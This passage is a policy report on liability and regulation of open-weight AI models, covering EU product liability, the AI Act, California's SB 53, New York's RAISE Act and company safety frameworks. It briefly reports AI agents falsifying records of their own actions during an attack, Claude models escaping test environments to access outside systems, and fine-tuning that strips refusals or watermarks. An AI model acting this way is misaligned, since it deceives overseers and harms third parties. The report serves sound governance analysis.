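The directive still lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence is unavailable if the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that is within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's update or modification.

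If a company sells an app that calculates insulin doses and an update makes the app miscalculate, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the app worked on the day of sale. The company can also be liable for harm caused by a missing safety update, even though the directive does not oblige it to supply updates. If the company supplies the update and a patient neglects to install it, a court can reduce or refuse the patient's compensation.

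It is harder to say whether the developer of a published model still has control. The developer can nearly always publish a corrected version, which looks like an ability to supply updates, but it cannot make anyone install them. Most open licences also expressly allow people to modify the model. Read literally, that permission could count as authorising every change a stranger makes, including removing safeguards. But a court might well decide that a change is authorised only if the manufacturer approved that particular change, since under the directive's preamble, merely failing to prohibit an added component is not consent.

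Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. For AI, this test could leave a careful developer more exposed to liability than one that never considered the modification. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested versions of it without refusals, so it clearly foresaw that change. Someone who removes the refusals could therefore argue that the modification was not substantial.

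The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The table shows how the rules would probably apply in five cases, assuming the model or app is defective and counts as a product.

| Case | Who is probably liable |
|---|---|
| A developer's update makes its hosted model dangerous | The developer |
| A company publishes a defective model as part of its business | The company |
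| A company substantially alters a published model and sells it | The company that altered it |
| A university gives away a model, and a company builds it into a paid app | The app company |
| A hobbyist alters a model and posts it free of charge | Possibly nobody |

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU AI Act, which is separate from the liability rules, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and first supplied it in Europe. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a modifier becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities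 or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A cheap fine-tune that removes a model's refusals comes nowhere near this criterion. Take a model with a trillion weights and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of training, just enough for the AI Diffusion Rule to have covered it. A third of that is 4 × 10²⁵. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with 51 examples. If each example has 400 tokens and the modifier goes through the set ten times, the fine-tuning covers 204,000 tokens, which at six operations per weight per token comes to

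6 × 10¹² × 204,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tune used about 33 million times less computing than it would take to make the modifier a provider. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or 2.7 million times more than the fine-tune used. But a company that used 40% of the original amount of computing to teach the model Finnish would become a provider, although it had probably made the model no more dangerous.

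The Commission sensibly set the threshold high so that, for example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its record format would not have to write technical documentation and a copyright policy for it. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and says it may change its approach.

The guidelines are not binding and call the one-third figure "indicative", so the European Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, regardless of how much compute it takes. But the Commission's *General FAQ* makes this argument harder to sustain, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third compute threshold.

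### Hosting platforms

If the modifier owes no duties or cannot be found, the website that hosts the altered model may be the only organisation able to act. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the company that uploads its model to a repository, not the repository itself. The Product Liability Directive also imposes little liability on platforms. A platform can be liable if consumers buy through it, it appears to be the supplier, and it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of a victim's request. A site offering free downloads would seldom meet these conditions.

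Hugging Face is by far the most important of these platforms for this purpose. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) writes that the platform hosts more than 3 million models and promises that it will remain open to models from every developer. A platform can delete a model, close the uploader's account, or require users to identify themselves before they download. But removals can affect political speech. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that Hugging Face removed models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023.

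Keeping a deleted model off a platform is harder than deleting it. The platform can calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and block any upload with the same hash. But changing one weight in a model with 753 billion, or compressing the file, produces a different hash. The platform then needs a test that recognises altered copies. If its test wrongly matched one model in a thousand, it would flag about 3,000 unrelated models in a collection of 3 million. The uploader can also use a website in another country or a file-sharing network with no central operator.

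### Whether use restrictions survive

Some developers release their models under licences that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found one family of these licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. The European Commission accepts that a licence can include reasonable and proportionate safety restrictions and still count as open-source under the AI Act.

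These restrictions usually disappear as people build new models from old ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and followed 133,812 models descended from them. One step might be a fine-tune, a compressed copy or a merger of two models. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction after h steps roughly followed

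2^(−h/1.31)

By this formula, 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five.

Xu and colleagues also found that the public record was good enough to establish which restrictions applied, if any, for 38% of models one step from the original. The figure was above half at some of the next few steps, but only 9% at the seventh.

The restrictions disappear because copying a model's weights also copies its abilities, while somebody has to write out the restrictions again on each new model's page. Ordinary software is different because a package, in Python for example, lists the other packages it needs, so anyone can look up their licences. Xu and colleagues scored Python licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict), starting with packages that scored 1. The average fell to 0.42 after two steps but then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth.

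Platforms could improve this, depending on the rule they choose. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the platform copied restrictions from a model's ancestors when the model's own licence information was missing. Applying this rule to as many as half of the models with missing information did not move the seven-step limit, beyond which at least 80% of models are impossible to assess. Many families have no ancestor with a readable licence to copy. Requiring a declaration for every model, with a restrictive licence as the default, worked better. When the platform enforced this for 75% of the models with missing information, the limit moved to about 20 steps on average, although results varied widely between simulations.

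The study covers only what the public can see, so a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. Sometimes people who modify a model replace the restriction with more permissive terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes models built on Meta's Llama 3 whose pages wrongly list a standard open-source licence. Restrictions are lost even more often when people build models into applications, where *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI were kept only 4.2% of the time.

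A criminal will ignore the licence, but its restrictions matter more to an honest company, which would obey them if it knew about them, and to a platform that wants clear grounds for removing a model. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, a 2024 review of tools for developers, describes such licences as better at establishing norms than at binding people as a contract would.

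### Tracing a copy

If the label is missing or false, an investigator can look for evidence in the model itself or in what it produces. One example is a text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The software might secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves before generating each word and slightly favour words from one half. A reader wouldn't notice, but given a long enough passage, a program that can reproduce the divisions could detect that the favoured words appear more often than expected.

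The developer of a hosted model can add a watermark to every answer, but someone who runs a published model can leave out the software that does this. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how the model generates text. Paraphrasing the text with another model can also weaken the watermark.

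A fingerprint identifies the model instead of its text. An investigator who has the weights of both the suspect model and the original can compare them directly, since light fine-tuning leaves a model close to its parent. An investigator who can only query the suspect model can ask it unusual questions and check whether it gives the same peculiar answers as the original. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing information about a model's origins, which could also show where someone dropped a restriction.

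Fingerprints would be useful in commercial disputes. Duan (2026), in *Output derivatives clause*, gives the example of Cursor, a programming software company that built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. Fingerprints are much less useful after a crime, when an investigator may have only the malicious code that a model wrote and no access to the model itself. A distilled model is also difficult to match, because its weights differ from the original's.

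Even a perfect match identifies only the parent model, not the person who altered it. A developer that gives weights to 200 approved partners could mark each copy slightly differently, so that a leaked file would point to the partner responsible. This doesn't work for a public download, because everyone gets the same file.

### Three views of responsibility

In a hypothetical case, a French company publishes a model in 2027 as part of its business. An anonymous person in another country removes the model's refusals and posts the modified version free of charge. A criminal in a third country uses that version to find a security flaw in a brand of home storage device, breaks into one and erases an Irish family's photographs.

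**The developer answers for foreseeable misuse.** The French company knew that someone would remove the model's refusals, because someone nearly always does. It also profits from the release, and it was the only party that could have prevented every later copy. If it expected a 1% chance of having to pay €1 billion, publishing would have an added expected cost of €10 million, so it might test the model more carefully or wait. Gomes is sceptical of restricting open weights but wants commercial distributors to bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm.

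This view gives the Irish family someone to sue, even though the modifier is anonymous. They would still have to show that the criminal used this model, which may be impossible, and that the model was defective. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose technical evidence and presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove. If the developer were outside the EU, the family could sue an importer or official representative in Europe, but a free download might have neither.

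The main objection to holding the developer liable is that a criminal caused the harm. A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits a model that gives a patient the wrong dose better than one that a criminal misuses, because the charger explodes without anyone's help. The directive holds a manufacturer fully liable when a third party contributes to the harm, but only if the product was already defective. A kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can stab a person with it. A developer that advertised its model's refusals as reliable protection, knowing that a few dozen examples could remove them, would have a weaker defence.

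**The person who modifies or misuses the model is responsible.** They chose to do harm, while the developer supplied something that most people use honestly. A developer held liable for every stranger's crime might stop publishing its models, and hospitals and researchers would lose a useful tool. The Commission makes a related argument for its one-third criterion, saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. That is fair when somebody trains the model on trillions more tokens, but a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals.

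If the modifier is anonymous and abroad, this view leaves the family with nothing. The police would need records from the hosting platform and help from at least one foreign government. Even if they found the modifier, the Product Liability Directive would probably not apply to someone who posted a model for free as a hobby. The criminal could go to prison but might have no money to pay compensation.

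**The law should place each duty on someone who can carry it out.** *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer cannot monitor, update or switch off a downloaded copy. Requiring the developer to do so would be pointless. Instead, the platform would have to remove the altered model after learning of it, cloud companies would have to stop running it, and the maker of the storage box would have to repair the flaw.

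This works fairly well against the anonymous modifier, because none of these companies has to know who that person is. It may also give the family its best claim. If the flaw made the storage box defective, its manufacturer is liable even though a criminal exploited it. The family does not need to prove which model the criminal used, or even that the criminal used one.

This view would let a developer escape its duties by giving up control. A company would have to monitor users for years if it hosted its model, but would have no duties from the day after it published the same model. The law can prevent this by treating publication as the developer's last use of its control and requiring the developer to test altered versions and warn likely targets before publishing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* goes further and concludes that developers should not publish the most capable models.

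With that correction, practical control is the best guide to who should prevent harm, but a poorer guide to who should pay for it, because a platform that promptly removes the model has done nothing wrong and the storage box may have met every reasonable standard. European lawmakers are still arguing about such gaps. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for one.

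The Product Liability Directive already allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to claim from, preferably without using public money. Companies that publish models commercially could fund such a scheme according to their revenue. The family could then receive compensation even if nobody identified the person who modified the model, although developers outside Europe might never contribute.

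## What AI laws and company safety frameworks require after deployment

Compensation helps victims after harm occurs, but lawmakers have also begun to require AI developers to take steps beforehand. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and the EU AI Act already covers developers that supply powerful models in Europe. Most of the new duties end when the developer releases the model, and those that continue depend heavily on what the developer can still observe.

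### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if its annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's text.

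A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to deploy a model, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models that only the company's staff use. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

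California's SB 53 lets companies decide how strong their safeguards are. A developer that planned to protect its model weights only against amateurs could meet the duty to describe its security by saying so in its framework. Once the framework is public, the company is legally required to follow it, but can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Seveso III requires states to forbid the use of chemical sites with seriously deficient precautions, but SB 53 gives no official a similar power over models.

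Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore publish a transparency report at release, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. But the framework's security section only has to cover unreleased weights, and the law doesn't require developers to track downloaded copies. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals has no duties under the law either, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations.

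SB 53 is stricter than the usual marginal-risk argument in one respect. A developer may ignore the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the public source is not a general-purpose AI model. For example, the developer could cite a textbook, but not the same answer from GLM-5.3.

### Which incidents developers must report to California

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

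- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

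The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

An AI developer that discovers its weights have been stolen therefore has no incident to report under the first heading until somebody is hurt. By contrast, the holder of a radioactive source must report a theft to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within four hours, whether or not anyone has been exposed. Legislators may have wanted to avoid many reports about minor intrusions, but possible targets lose the chance to prepare.

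The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the definition leaves out. There is no public evidence that anyone was injured or that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the fourth heading could apply. It might, because some agents had falsified records of their own actions, and the test they were taking was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether the company filed one.

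Another duty fits that case better because it covers models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model behind most of the attack. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which seems to include copies of published models on other people's computers. The weakness is that the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and it may never discover one involving such a copy. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so the first report about a published model might well come from a hospital that had been attacked.

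The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. These companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to SB 53, with additions on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Developers have no duties under the act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

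The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster, it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Davis Polk explains that, as in California, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework. They will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

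New York may also be able to adapt its rules more easily. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office could at least clarify what developers should report about models they have published.

### The EU Code of Practice

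The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the model under a free and open-source licence.

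Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show how providers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. The deadlines and methods in the Code's Safety and Security chapter are therefore commitments by the signatories, and the Act itself is much more general.

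A signatory states which attackers its security is intended to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. It keeps its protections in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. If open-weight models keep trailing hosted models as closely as they did in 2026, a hosted model could become exempt within a year of its release. The exemption is reasonable if the downloadable model is better at everything, but riskier if the hosted model is weaker overall and unusually good in one area, such as biology.

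After release, signatories to the Code keep gathering evidence about the risks. They can collect user feedback, pay rewards for reported flaws, watch software repositories and public forums, and analyse usage records where they have them. They also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. If new evidence undermines the case for releasing a model, the developer updates the report it has sent to the European Commission's AI Office. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer's options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A recall of published weights under the Code would face the same difficulty as one under Article 93 of the Act.

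The Code does not ban open weights, but it calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It also suggests staged access, with the weights held back at first. Hossain and colleagues got harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models they tampered with, so a developer could hardly claim that refusal training alone would keep a published model safe. Under a strict reading of the Code, the developer would have to show that the model is not dangerous even without refusals.

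The Code also has a much better rule on theft than California does.

| Event involving the model | EU Code: first report | California: report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is one of the four kinds of incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if theft leads to death or injury |
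| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is one of the four kinds of incident |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it is one of the four kinds of incident |

The European deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code expressly covers a model that copies out its own weights. If OpenAI's agents had done that, the company would have had five days to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had been hurt.

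Signatories also make it easier for customers and people who modify their models to report incidents to them. This is probably the most useful provision for a published model, because it does not depend on the developer observing the harm directly. The developer's full reports to the AI Office are not public, and the developer publishes a summary only where that is needed to reduce the risk.

### The White House Accord

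The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

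1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

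The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some in December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

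Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The auditors could still be useful. Anthropic complained that RAND had assessed its security without seeing its internal systems, which an auditor hired by the company could inspect. The auditor could check who can open the weights file, or whether an alarm at 3 am reaches anyone who can stop a run. But the company chooses who will judge it, which is the same weakness Jackson and Ford saw in the investigation at OpenAI.

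The four layers apply to controls inside the company. For an open-weight model, an auditor could examine what the developer tested before publication but would have no more access to downloaded copies than anyone else.

### Government review before release

US President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models 30 days before public release. Some operators of critical infrastructure can also get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

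The White House AI vetting plan appears to exclude open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to these models. Xinhua also reported that the policy covered only the most advanced closed American models, but said the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities advanced enough. Both reports date from early August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

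Nobody outside the process can check this against the text, because the White House finalised the framework in August without releasing it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

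Exempting open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can reverse their release. The exemption makes more sense if the administration mainly wants to examine the most capable models, because open-weight models are some months behind. It may also have wanted to avoid burdening American developers of open-weight models when Chinese companies publish so many of the strongest ones.

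The arrangement also ends at release. After that, CAISI can download and test an open-weight model, as it did with GLM-5.2, but it can't retrieve the weights if the result is bad. For hosted models, the government has shown that it can intervene later by other means. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made the voluntary review compulsory in practice. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

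The executive order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, but Conner argues that companies will treat a request as an order after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's behaviour fits this, though it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Either way, such pressure works only on a company that still has something to switch off or hold back.

### What companies promise

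The companies' frameworks contain most of the detail that the laws leave out. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and the guidance that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives each version's year.

| Question | Anthropic (2025) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) | Z.ai and Concordia AI (2026) |
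|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does it guard against weight theft? | Stronger security as abilities grow, aimed mainly at attackers without state backing | Stricter security for models rated "High" | Recommended security levels that rise with ability | Restricted access for high-risk models, with protection against theft as far as practicable | Matters only until publication |
| What if it discovers a dangerous ability later? | Adds temporary safeguards until the full ones are ready | Urgent internal review | Updates its safety assessment with evidence from use | No detailed procedure for released models | Periodic review of the danger threshold |
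| When would it withdraw a model? | If temporary safeguards are not enough | The board can reverse a decision to deploy | No detailed procedure | No detailed procedure | Can restrict a model only before publication |
| How does it treat published weights? | Keeps Claude's weights closed | Tested altered versions of gpt-oss before release | Warns that people with the weights can remove safeguards | Does not release models rated high-risk | Lower danger threshold than for hosted models |
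| Whom does it contact in an emergency? | A US government body, when a model first needs stronger protection | Its internal safety group and senior leaders | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Nobody named | Relies on others to respond after publication |

The strongest promise in the table is Anthropic's on withdrawing models. Its 2025 policy committed it to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not make the model safe enough in time, and to delete the weights if it could not secure them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced many of the policy's fixed commitments with regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. Its admission of security weaknesses in the August risk report shows that the new approach can produce candid information. But SB 53's duty to comply is limited, because it holds a company to its current framework and lets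 it adopt a weaker one.

The wording of a framework also affects what it binds a company to do. Google DeepMind says it "aims" to inform governments, so a prosecutor would find it difficult to prove a violation if the company decided not to. Z.ai's document is guidance for developers in general, so readers can't assume that Z.ai has committed to every recommendation in it.

Companies sometimes handle problems better than their written plans provide for, as OpenAI did when it quickly reversed its GPT-4o update. For models with published weights, the only substantial measures in the table come before release.

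The requirements for emergency contacts are the least satisfactory. A developer may keep an internal list of contacts, as a chemical site does, but an unpublished list is little help to a hospital or rival company that needs to reach the developer urgently. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include a way for a person to communicate with the developer, but a web form that staff read only on weekdays would presumably meet this requirement.

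### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public case of California fining a developer under SB 53, or of the European Commission fining one under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has had that power only since August 2026, and New York's law has not taken effect. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027. The report will combine and anonymise the incidents, so it may show how many companies have reported but not which ones.

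In the best-known allegation of a breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 makes a company's framework legally binding, so whether the company broke the law can depend on how one ambiguous sentence is interpreted, which also gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

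Several incidents have become public because companies disclosed them. Mascellino lists four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. None of these proves a legal breach, because the American laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions, follow them and report certain kinds of harm, and a company can do all three and still have a model escape its control.

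The most forceful government action against a released model was still the June export directive, which relied on a law Congress did not write for AI safety. SB 53 has published definitions and deadlines but grants no power to stop a model.
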